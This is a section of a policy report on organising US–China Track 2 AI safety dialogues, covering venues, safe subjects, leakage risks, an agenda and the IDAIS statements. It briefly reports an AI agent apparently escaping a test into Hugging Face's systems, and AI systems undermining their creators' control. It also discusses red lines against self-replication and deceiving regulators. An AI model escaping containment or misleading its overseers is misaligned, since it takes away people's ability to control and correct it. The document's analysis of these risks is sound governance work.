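The simplest response to the travel restrictions is to meet in China, where Chinese participants need no exit approval. Concordia AI's safety forum in Shanghai in July 2026, for example, listed Yoshua Bengio and Alondra Nelson on its programme alongside Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan. Meeting in China also offers the best chance to include company engineers, who may be the least able to travel. But the visitors then face the legal and personal risks, and some American officials and company employees will be unable to go. The host controls the venue, the guest list and often the interpreters. Chinese participants may also speak more cautiously than they would in a neutral country.

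Organizers could also invite academics and leave out company staff. Universities have more experience with foreign exchanges, and the recent reports concern private companies. Academics may still be unable to come, since prominent ones were under travel restrictions first. Leaving out company staff would also worsen the shortage of industry participants that the dialogues already had in 2024. A professor can explain a testing method but may not know why a company released a model before the test was finished. As a partial remedy, the professor could collect written answers from companies beforehand, after their lawyers have approved them.

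Online meetings require no visas or exit approval, cost little and let a group meet every month. Export and secrecy rules still apply, because sharing an unpublished file by video link is as much a transfer as handing it over on a memory stick. Participants have to assume that somebody may be recording, and they lose the private conversations over dinner where people often say what they could not say in the session. Online calls work well for comparing published test results but badly for discussing how a government might react in a crisis.

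Whatever the format, the organiser should ask each Chinese invitee early and privately what approvals they need, and should announce no names until the approvals arrive. It helps to invite two people from each institution, so that a late refusal does not leave it unrepresented. If somebody withdraws without explanation, the organiser should accept it and keep the invitation open for the next round. An email asking why could create the record that the person was trying to avoid.

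## Choosing subjects both sides can discuss safely

A conversation that is lawful in both countries can still give a rival useful knowledge. In its 2024 brief on topics for Track 2 talks, IAPS describes two such risks. The first is capabilities diffusion, which the brief calls "proliferation", where participants share knowledge that helps others build AI with greater offensive or dual-use abilities. Writing sophisticated computer code, for example, is a dual-use ability because both software companies and hackers want it. The second is unintended disclosure, where participants reveal how capable their own country's AI is, even though their government would prefer to keep that secret.

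### How a safety discussion can leak

Diffusion is hard to avoid because many safety methods also make a model more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones people preferred. This makes the model less likely to do something harmful and also better at following instructions. An engineer who explained her company's unpublished methods for doing this well would help the other side build a model that is safer but also more competitive.

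Tests for dangerous abilities raise a similar difficulty. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, testers have to get the best performance they can from it, using carefully worded prompts or extra training. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the innocent-looking example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. A good test also gives anyone who wants to build a dangerous model a way to measure progress.

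Participants can disclose a capability without mentioning it. If someone says that her company has started testing whether its models can help make biological weapons, listeners may conclude that the newest model is good at biology. They may draw similar conclusions if a company suddenly tightens its precautions or a delegation keeps returning to cyberattacks. IAPS points out that the listeners may be wrong, but their government could still act on the mistake. Some participants will also disclose things deliberately because they think it builds trust.

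A government could use what it learns to attack a weakness or to plan around a strength. It is less clear whether disclosure also makes a race to build AI more dangerous. IAPS cites two theoretical models with different results. In the first, more disclosure increases the danger, but in the later one it does so only where a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. Participants could also leave meetings with an exaggerated idea of the other side's progress, and IAPS suggests debriefing them afterwards to check for this.

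IAPS gives no example of a Track 2 meeting that leaked in either way. Researchers and companies already publish much of their work on AI, so a two-day meeting will probably reveal little more unless somebody brings unpublished results. An organiser who controls the sharing of those results has dealt with most of the problem that an agenda can address. The brief does not discuss spying on attendees, which no choice of subject would prevent.

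### Subjects with less to leak

IAPS looked for subjects that people can discuss usefully from public information. Its suggestions for governance talks fall into three levels:

- Developers. Participants can compare experience of known precautions, such as assessing risks before release, bringing in outside auditors and restricting who may use a powerful model. They can also discuss whether company frameworks like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are a good idea. Chinese experts may know of useful practices that others have missed, because the expert survey behind IAPS's list seems to have covered only Western institutions.
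- Countries. Regulators with very different aims can still learn from each other, for example about whether to give AI to one regulator or to several. Participants can also ask which risks a country can handle alone, since national measures are often easier to adopt.
- International bodies. Here the subjects include which risks need joint action, whether AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and what a company would have to do to comply with a red line.

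A safe subject can become risky if somebody asks for more detail. Participants can safely discuss whether outsiders should audit models, but a full account of how one company's auditors look for misuse might reveal a model's design or training data. They can agree that companies should protect model weights from theft, but an engineer should not describe her own company's security measures. When they discuss which dangers regulators should tackle first, participants may draw on what they have seen in unreleased models.

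Among technical subjects, IAPS favours research that makes AI safer without making it much more useful. One such field studies how AI systems interact. The stock market "flash crash" of 2010 showed that even fairly simple algorithms can cause harm together, and if the systems belong to both countries, neither can solve the problem alone. IAPS also suggests methods for stopping AI systems from seeking power and for detecting abnormal behaviour.

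Filters that block harmful requests need more thought, because they can also enforce China's rule that generative AI must uphold "core socialist values".

IAPS was also fairly unconcerned about discussing tests of whether a model can escape human control. It reasoned that a rival could easily use better tests of weapons skills against the other side, but could hardly use an uncontrollable AI as a weapon. That distinction looks weaker after the July 2026 incident recalled by Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. An attacker would want an agent that can do that. IAPS had already conceded that methods for testing autonomy might help people build better agents, and an organiser should now treat unpublished tests of this kind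 almost as cautiously as tests of hacking.

### Rating research by the risk of cooperating

Bucknall and colleagues tried to be more systematic. They judged four areas of technical work, in which rivals already cooperate or people have urged them to, against four dangers. The first area is verification, which means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The others are protocols, which are agreed procedures, definitions and standards; infrastructure, which covers shared computers and software; and evaluations, which test what models can do and how safe they are.

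| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

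Protocols are the safest subject because people who write a standard mostly record what all the participants already know. The main risk is political, because countries and companies have used standards bodies to promote their own interests. Verification is nearly as safe, since it confirms claims about a system without improving it. But an inspector in a data centre might learn about its security, and a partner could hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and later exploit that flaw to fake compliance. To reduce the danger of hidden flaws, Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to look for flaws.

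In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. Much AI safety work is harder to separate from the system it protects. Human feedback is a poor subject for a meeting for this reason, but the two sides can safely discuss how to define an AI incident.

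The ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, who drew on published work and past cases and did not measure how much anyone had leaked. All of them worked at Western institutions, and a Chinese team might have worried more about verification. They also chose not to compare the benefits of cooperating in each area, so a low rating means only that a subject is fairly safe. The areas are also broad, so an organiser still has to assess the actual project. For example, Inspect, the British government's software for running tests, counts as infrastructure but probably exposes no secrets, and a test for biased answers is much less sensitive than one for hacking.

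### Where official documents overlap

A safe subject is of little use unless both sides care about it. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The set included laws, draft laws, standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. Researchers read the documents in their original languages and marked 430 passages that mentioned a risk or a way of governing AI. Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap between the countries' views on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

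The two countries' documents overlapped strongly on only four subjects. Both sets called for giving users more information about the systems they deal with, making those systems reliable, and having governments consult companies and experts. Both also presented AI as a tool for safety, for example for finding weaknesses in software. Few people would oppose any of this, so a meeting on these subjects should be friendly but might not achieve much.

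The moderate group contains more of what safety researchers care about, including dangerous capabilities, testing, outside audits and labels for AI-generated content, but the differences between the two sides matter as much here as the overlap. The question in American documents was whether a model would make it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon than an internet search would. The Chinese think tank CAICT tested models on hazardous chemicals as part of content security, alongside gambling and pornography, mainly to check whether the model would produce forbidden text. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one 2024 draft and removed them from a later one. Even researchers who name chemical weapons as their subject instead of *anquan* therefore have to specify what their test measures.

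Overlap was weak on privacy, legal liability, risk assessment and the disclosure of information about AI systems. The weak overlap on disclosure suggests that companies in the two countries may not start reporting their accidents to each other soon.

Based on this, the researchers recommended that governments discuss tests for national security risks and ways to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other non-state groups. They would have standards bodies handle reliability and resistance to attack. They would also invite Chinese companies to work with the Western industry group that develops labels showing where a picture or video came from. For Track 2, they suggested newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain amount of computing power or using AI to test other AI.

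The comparison is now somewhat out of date. Executive agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Some of the common ground probably remains, since Xiao reports that the Trump administration issued an order and a memorandum on AI security in June 2026 that also call for testing frontier models. Chinese practice has changed too, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's later tests of 18 models show.

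Official documents may also differ from what companies do, and two countries can agree on a subject that hardly matters. In an earlier version of their work, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) explained that they had set aside subjects too sensitive for the two countries. Their method therefore could not identify a valuable subject on which Washington and Beijing disagree.

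### What practitioners think could work

Kimmel polled 7 former officials who had taken part in talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, along with 6 Track 2 participants. They scored each of the twelve subjects from 1 to 5, once for feasibility and once for value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks could make real progress despite all the ways such talks fail. Value meant how much the subject mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

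Both groups thought cooperation on these subjects was valuable, although the Track 2 group considered them more urgent. They disagreed mainly about feasibility. The two subjects to which the former officials gave better than even odds were nuclear risk, on which the presidents had already made a statement in 2024, and using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four subjects led:

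- the risk that AI helps someone to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state groups
- nuclear risk.

The first three are close to being one subject, so this is a shorter list than it appears.

The two groups probably differed because of their experience. The officials had seen talks with China collapse over events unrelated to the agenda, and agreements fail after signing. People in unofficial talks seldom have to get a text past several ministries, so progress may look easier to them than it is. They had also chosen to spend their time on AI dialogue, which people who think it hopeless rarely do. But the officials could be too pessimistic about AI dialogue if they were judging it by trade or military talks. Kimmel did not test any of these explanations.

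The poll cannot show which group was right, or even that former officials in general are more pessimistic. If one respondent had given a subject 5 instead of 2, the average would have risen by 0.43 points in the group of seven and by 0.5 in the group of six, which could easily change the order of the subjects. Kimmel recruited his respondents from his own contacts, with some referrals for the Track 2 group, so they may share his views or know each other. With twelve subjects, two scores and two groups, a few striking differences would also turn up by chance.

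Kimmel's results are still useful as advice from 13 people who know the work. Encouragingly, they put misuse by non-state groups near the top, as Siddiqui and colleagues did. However, Kimmel took some of his twelve subjects from their study, and Siddiqui was also a joint lead author on the paper that rated technical research, so the three studies confirm each other less than independent ones would.

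Organisers face a conflict because preventing biological misuse is among the subjects practitioners value most, but tests for such misuse are among the least safe to share.

### What Chinese experts asked for in May 2026

Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and Cai Cuihong each published proposals in the days around President Trump's visit to Beijing. AI Safety in China notes that such views are not government policy but help shape the debate. The proposals are still some of the best public evidence of what Chinese participants might want, because Beijing had not said publicly what it hoped to get from the official talks, as Xiao complained that September.

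In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and asked for small steps on narrow subjects: exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, work on terminology, scenario exercises, and ways to communicate about incidents when nobody is sure who caused them. Her main worry was that one country would mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack. AI systems act fast, so a government might have little time to find out what had happened. She suggested the scenario exercises could be "joint or parallel". In a parallel exercise, each side would work through the same invented crisis at home, and the two could then compare their decisions without revealing how their systems work.

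In September she put possible subjects for the official talks in order, starting with misuse by non-state groups, including a voluntary list of cyber activities that both countries would consider unacceptable. Malfunctions came next, followed by broader effects, such as those on children and jobs, which she thought might be the least politically sensitive. These broader effects could be a good first subject for two delegations that have never met, though discussing them would do little to reduce catastrophic risks.

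Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* describes the 2024 nuclear statement as a foundation for managing risk more widely. According to AI Safety in China, Sun wanted to extend the statement to other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and to have China and the United States work out in more detail how to assess and control the risks. He also proposed cooperation on terrorism, deepfakes, AI agents that escape control, employment, climate change and public health. These are too many subjects for a single meeting, so the list is more useful for finding one that a particular participant knows well.

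Cai (2026) was the most explicit about conditions. In *Shared safety responsibility*, she wrote that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into risk assessment or technology review rules defined by the United States alone. She was willing to exchange model-testing methods, risk classifications and safety incident reports, and to make the two countries' evaluation formats compatible. But she would not accept one country's test results as an international standard, or let safety tests become an excuse for intrusive audits of a model's weights, training data or main engineering details. She also objected to using AI security as a reason to restrict open models, scientific exchange or the movement of talented people.

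Many Americans would refuse the same audits if China proposed them. Cai's conditions rule out less than they seem to, since two teams can compare published tests without looking inside each other's models. But they do affect how Americans should make the offer. An American group that wants a Chinese team to run its test could offer to run a Chinese test in return, such as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance's ForesightSafety Bench. Both teams could then criticise both tests.

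Cai's conditions are a bigger obstacle to verification, which Bucknall and colleagues rated as fairly safe. A country that wants to check how its rival trained a model may need some of the information she would withhold. Bucknall and colleagues mention research on audits whose results outsiders can confirm. Such audits might meet part of her objection if they can work without exposing the model. For now, participants could discuss what an audit would have to prove.

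American officials' stated aim fits these proposals fairly well. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the talks would try to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state groups, which Xiao, Sun and Cai all regard as a danger. The two sides may disagree about the remedy, because one way to stop the spread is to restrict open release, which is close to what Cai warned against.

### Four subjects and an agenda

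Suppose an organiser is planning a two-day Track 2 meeting between American and Chinese engineers, biosecurity specialists and policy experts. Colleagues have suggested discussing evaluation methods, biological misuse, incident reporting and training techniques. For each subject, the organiser asks whether progress would reduce a serious risk, whether these participants could make progress, and what someone could learn that would help them build more powerful AI or reveal what an unreleased model can do.

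| Subject | Value | Feasibility | Leakage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | High | Medium | Low for definitions, higher for real cases | Start with it |
| Evaluation methods | High | Medium | Low for published tests, high for unpublished ones | Include |
| Biological misuse | High | Medium | Low for safeguards, high for tests and laboratory detail | Include safeguards only |
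| Training techniques | Medium | Low | High | Leave out |

These are judgements, and another organiser could reasonably change some of them.

Incident reporting is valuable because an accident in one country can cause damage or alarm in the other. Xiao and Cai both asked for work on it, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with a common definition of an AI incident. The 2024 documents overlap only weakly on disclosure, which is a reason not to begin with a duty to report. Reports of real incidents can also reveal what a system is able to do. For example, a company that reports an agent's escape reveals that its agent was able to escape.

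Evaluation methods have support from both countries, but participants would have to address the difference between testing for forbidden text and testing for practical help to an attacker. Both governments fear biological misuse, but it gets only a medium score for feasibility because the former officials in Kimmel's poll gave it no better than even odds. Training techniques are unsuitable because the best ones are commercial secrets that company staff may not discuss, and explaining them could require an export licence from either country. Participants don't need a dialogue to read the papers that are already published.

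The agenda could then look like this:

1. First morning: incidents. Everyone reads public accounts of the Hugging Face case. Each delegation writes down whether it would count as an incident, whom it would warn and what it would want to know if it received the warning. The group then tries an invented case in which a faulty AI system appears to be attacking the other country. It should finish with a draft definition and a short list of facts that a warning ought to contain. Nobody describes an unpublished incident or a software weakness that still needs repair.
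2. First afternoon: evaluation. Each side presents one published test and its results on an open model. The group compares how the two tests decide that an answer is dangerous, and drafts a common format for reporting results. Unpublished prompts, methods of extra training and results from unreleased models stay out of the discussion.
3. Second morning: biological misuse. The group discusses who should check a model before its open release, how companies that sell synthetic DNA should screen their customers, and what each government could tell the other about a terrorist group that tries to use AI. Nobody brings test questions, names a promising pathogen or shows a model's answers.
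4. Second afternoon: the drafts. Participants choose the one that most deserves further work and say who at home could use it.

Incidents come first because the discussion can start from an event that everyone has read about. By the time the group reaches biology, people will have had some practice staying within the limits. Someone who is unsure whether to mention a result can ask herself whether she would be free to include it in a public lecture.

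The agenda also depends on who can attend. Unless each country sends a biosecurity specialist, the organiser should drop the third session and give the time to evaluation. If the Chinese engineers do not get permission to travel, the policy experts can still discuss incidents, but they probably could not usefully compare tests without the people who run them.

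## Planning and running a meeting

Once the agenda is set, an organiser still has to find money, a host and a room, and decide who will come, which languages they will speak and what outsiders will be told afterwards. The 2023 guide by Guest and colleagues covers most of these choices. Its advice is based on past cases and judgement, not trials. The cases are mainly Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. The guide also draws on two handbooks for Track 2 diplomacy, which mostly deal with violent conflicts, often within one country. Guest and colleagues wrote that they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues, and that organisers should depart from a recommendation when the reason for it does not apply.

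### Money, host and venue

The guide bases its case for neutral funding mainly on Pugwash's trouble with Cyrus Eaton. Organisers of AI dialogues also have to decide whether to take money from AI developers. The Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), says on its IDAIS page that it accepts none from corporate AI labs. A developer's money might help bring its engineers to the meeting, but its competitors' staff could stay away, and critics could dismiss any statement about regulation as lobbying.

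Chinese participants may see a foundation as American even if their US counterparts consider it neutral. Each side could pay for its own travel, which also tests whether both want the meeting. In mainland China, a foreign group has to register or file through a Chinese partner before it pays for anything.

A local co-host can help with visas, internal approvals and invitations to officials. It also gains some control over the guest list and the venue, so the two organisers should agree in writing on who decides what.

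Jones, an experienced Track 2 practitioner cited by Guest and colleagues, recommends a comfortable venue that everyone can reach and neither side controls, with time for shared meals and excursions. Singapore and Switzerland are options because both have fairly good relations with the United States and China. Chinese participants still need travel approval to attend a meeting at a neutral venue, so a series can also alternate between countries. The five International Dialogues have taken place in England, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, but never in the United States.

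### Whom to invite

Guest and colleagues would look for people who want to solve the problem, understand how hard it is and will keep to the meeting's rules. Participants should also be well connected and ready to look beyond official positions. These two qualities often conflict, because a person with good access to a ministry may have to repeat its views in front of foreigners. An organiser may therefore need some people who are well connected and others who can look beyond official positions.

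They also recommend inviting people who disagree with each other about the other country. If every American participant already favours cooperation with China, critics in Washington can easily dismiss the result. A hawk who follows the rules will also raise objections that the group would otherwise first hear from officials.

Participants from third countries bring expertise and can make the event look less like a contest, but more points of view make agreement harder. Choosing them purely for expertise may also leave the Chinese participants outnumbered by those from the United States and its allies. Of the ten countries that produced the most AI research in the figures the guide cites, only India was neither the United States, China nor a clear American ally. Guests from neutral countries would correct the imbalance, though fewer of them may have the right background. Two delegations may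 be enough for a discussion of how Washington and Beijing should warn each other about an incident.

In a series of meetings, the organiser also has to decide how many people to replace each time. Suppose ten Americans meet ten Chinese participants, which makes 100 cross-border pairs. If the organiser replaces five people on each side before the next meeting, 25 pairs will have met before and 75 will be new. Replacing two on each side would leave 64 old pairs and make 36 new ones.

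Pairing people who have not worked together before helps more participants get to know each other, but established pairs are more likely to speak frankly. Frank discussion took years to develop in the unofficial nuclear talks with China, which is a reason to replace few participants at first. A change of subject is a good reason to replace more.

### Secrecy and interpretation

Most Track 2 meetings need a rule about quotation. Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. They are less sure about keeping the participant list secret. Secrecy lowers the political risk of attending and protects participants from association with a controversial attendee. But it prevents them from gaining credit for their work, and an anonymous group attracts less attention. As a compromise, the organiser can publish some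 of the names and say that the list is incomplete. Guest and colleagues think organisers neither can nor should hide the names from governments.

The Asilomar organisers invited journalists. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought this had kept the conference from looking like a secretive meeting whose conclusions everybody else had to accept. Inviting journalists would suit a public meeting on safety standards better than one where a Chinese engineer might criticise her employer.

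Inviting only people who speak fluent English saves the cost of interpreters, but it keeps the dialogue within a small circle and shuts out some good engineers. Interpreters allow a wider choice of participants, provided they know machine learning as well as both languages. The glossaries that Brookings and Tsinghua have published can help them prepare.

Consecutive interpretation, in which the speaker stops while the interpreter repeats each passage, roughly halves the speaking time. In a meeting with 18 hours of sessions and 20 participants, each person would have about 27 minutes to speak instead of 54. Simultaneous interpretation through headsets saves most of this time, but it costs more and gives interpreters less time to think about unfamiliar terms. Sending short papers in both languages beforehand helps with either method.

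Any text the meeting publishes needs the same care. Two of the International Dialogues' statements differ between their English and Chinese versions. In the English version of the first, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while in the Chinese version they believe it will. The latest statement appears in both languages in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The English version puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, and the Chinese version puts the stakes at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These differences do not affect the recommendations, but a hostile reader could use them to question how carefully the signatories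 had read the text. Someone fluent in both languages should compare the versions line by line before anyone signs.

### Running the sessions

Guest and colleagues want participants to work on a problem together, as scientists might, rather than negotiate. They suggest starting with shared goals and putting technical questions on the agenda, because these more often have a right answer. Berg recalled that the scientists at Asilomar were most interested in practical matters, such as making modified organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory.

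A facilitator can supply a fact or an existing proposal that some participants do not know, restate an unclear point, or comment on how the discussion is going. Jones once chaired two groups that were each waiting for the other to act first. He noticed that each thought its own side's politics were messy and the other's orderly, and pointing this out broke the deadlock.

If the full group is stuck, a smaller working group may do better, especially if its members share a profession. Jones gives the example of Indian and Pakistani submariners, who might trust each other sooner than their full delegations would. At an AI meeting, the people who run tests could work out a format for reporting results while the policy experts discuss who should receive the results. Each working group needs time to report back and either its own interpreter or a shared language.

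### Statement, readout or neither

Guest and colleagues expect most of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own institutions, but they also see uses for a readout, a short public account of a closed meeting. A readout can show that experts in both countries are worried, which may weaken each side's belief that the other would never take precautions in return. Participants can also use it to propose policies or research. For example, the American National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad adopted recommendations from Asilomar's summary statement.

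A signed statement has the signatories' reputations behind it, but they must all accept the same wording, and drafting it can take up much of the meeting. People who are not free to sign may feel that they cannot come. The organisers of a meeting in London on 4 December 2025, attended by 140 people according to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), chose a looser form. The think tank's account of the discussions, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), groups proposed red lines under seven headings, from manipulation to autonomous weapons, and says that they gathered "notable support" but not full consensus. Reporting the discussions in this way avoids a fight over wording, but readers cannot tell who supported a proposal or how many opposed it.

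A meeting can also produce a research agenda. Scientists from several countries met in Singapore in 2025 and wrote *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A new edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), followed in July. A laboratory or foundation can act on such an agenda without waiting for governments to agree.

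Whether a group publishes its results should depend on the purpose of the meeting. If it has drafted a definition of an AI incident, it should publish the draft so that others can criticise it. It may do better to publish nothing after simulating a crisis between the United States and China.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues are the best-documented series built around signed statements. Four scientists founded the series: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. All four signed all five statements.

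| Meeting | Hosts | Notable signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park), October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | The founders; Zeng Yi; Max Tegmark of MIT; Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | The founders; Geoffrey Hinton; former vice foreign minister Fu Ying; Zhang Peng, head of Zhipu; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance |
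| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | The founders; Hinton; Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland; Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu; Sam Bowman of Anthropic |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | The founders; Hinton; Bowman; Wei Kai of CAICT; Zhu Yibo of Stepfun |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | The founders |

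The Oxford group published its statement on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Four of the 19 signatories worked at Chinese institutions. The signatories asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including copies of open models, to monitor large data centres and to require independent audits. They wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with every copy, but the signatories did not specify the red lines.

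The signatories in Beijing, 13 of 24 of them from China, answered that question. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws five lines. It would not allow an AI system to:

- copy itself or improve itself unless people have expressly agreed and are helping
- "unduly" increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
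- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Silicon UK reported that the philosopher Toby Ord, who took part, described "remarkable agreement" on these matters. The red lines would be harder to test for than they were to agree on. An engineer could test whether a model copies itself, but to test whether it gains "undue" power, the engineer would first have to decide how much power is undue. The signatories recognised this problem and asked for methods to make the lines measurable.

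In Venice, the participants turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that national safety authorities work together on registering models, reporting incidents and planning for emergencies. Before deploying a model above certain thresholds, a developer would have to present a "safety case", an analysis strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. The signatories also wanted research on ways for one country to check another's claims. They dropped the demand for a third of research budgets and asked for international funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research.

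The news site Futurism found the Venice statement strong on remedies but vague about the risks. That criticism is fair if one reads the statement alone, but the statement refers back to the Beijing red lines for the risks. Each statement built on the last, which made the series more coherent but the individual texts harder for newcomers to follow.

The statement from the Shanghai meeting, also known as the Shanghai Consensus, cites as evidence examples of AI systems that had already shown a tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. According to the organisers' summary, the signatories asked for safety tests before release, monitoring before and after release, and research on systems that are safe by design. They repeated the call for red lines and added that outsiders must be able to verify them and that an international body should coordinate the work.

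In London the main subject changed from AI escaping human control to people misusing AI. The signatories predicted that within a year, people or groups with minimal capacity would have some of the cyberattack abilities of states. They asked governments and developers to agree on legally binding thresholds that would trigger testing and, if necessary, a delayed release. They also asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, and for developers of open models to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. Loss of control appears only in a warning near the end.

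This moved the series towards the subject that American officials and Chinese experts both raised a few weeks later, in May 2026. The London text is also easier to check than its predecessors, since anyone can see in April 2027 whether the prediction came true. It also contains a concession that is not obvious from the summaries, because Yao and Zhang signed a text that calls delaying release "particularly important" for open models, a sensitive idea in China.

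### What made the series possible, and who is missing

The founders' reputations attracted other people. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The founders also provided continuity while the membership changed. According to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, 11 of the 24 people who signed in Beijing had also signed at Oxford, and 7 people signed all of the first four statements.

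Well-known professors rarely have time to book rooms and arrange visas. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum, originally a project of the research non-profit FAR.AI, to do this work. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide led a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Few conveners could make such a trip without full-time staff. The Forum also found a local partner for each meeting.

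Heide wrote the 2023 guide with two co-authors, so the series is hardly an independent test of the guide's advice. The series follows the guide on funding, venues and third-country guests, but it also publishes its signatories' names, and the guide leaves open whether to do that.

Companies are poorly represented among the signatories. On the published lists for the first four statements, the only employee of a leading American developer is Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and nobody lists a post at OpenAI, Google or Meta. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and also advised xAI, signed in Shanghai. The Chinese signatories include the head of Zhipu and a co-founder of Stepfun, who have far more say over what their companies do than a researcher has, but nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Even a chief executive who signs is only recommending a policy to others, so the organisers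 could ask executives who sign to take one small step at their own companies before the next meeting.

Serving officials are rarer still. A senior manager at Singapore's digital regulator signed in Venice, and two people from the ministry think tank CAICT signed in Shanghai. No signatory lists a post in the American government. Officials have usually heard the results afterwards. In Beijing, the scientists finished their text on the first day and presented it to senior officials and chief executives on the second (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). In Venice, policy experts joined after the scientists had written the statement (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). This order lets scientists talk more freely, but officials see the proposals too late to point out which ones their ministry could never carry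 out.

Participants do not always sign a meeting's statement. Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the 2025 meeting, took part but is not on the list of signatories, although two of his researchers are. He may have had less freedom to sign than they did, or there may be a more ordinary reason.

The organisers also choose people who already take extreme risks seriously, so the participants' agreement shows less about scientific opinion in either country than the word "consensus" suggests. Because the discussions are private, outsiders cannot see what the participants disagreed about or left out to agree on a common text.

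An American organiser would find the Beijing meeting harder to repeat, because the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhipu are now on the Entity List.

### Signs that a meeting is going wrong

Prepared speeches are the earliest sign that a meeting is going badly. If each delegation reads out its country's achievements, the first morning may pass without a question, especially as consecutive interpretation doubles the length of each speech. The organiser can collect the texts beforehand and open the session with a question about them. Some Chinese and American participants may need to state an official position so that they can report that they did. Letting them do this once, early and briefly, is kinder than interrupting them.

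Disputes over chips, like the one McGuire describes in the official talks of 2024, are harder to stop because both sides care about them and nobody in the room can settle them. A facilitator can acknowledge the complaint, note it down and leave it to the governments' economic talks. If the group keeps coming back to it, one side may have come mainly to make that complaint, and the organiser should find out over dinner whether this is so instead of forcing the agenda through. Guest and colleagues advise spending little time on military uses of AI, because discussing them encourages people to think about winning.

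People who are talking past each other often appear to agree. Everyone may support "testing", for example, and move on without noticing that they mean different things by it. The facilitator can ask each side to explain the other's proposal in its own words, or show both sides the same answer from a model and ask whether it is dangerous. These exercises can reveal a misunderstanding over a word like *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", before the two sides have spent a year working together.

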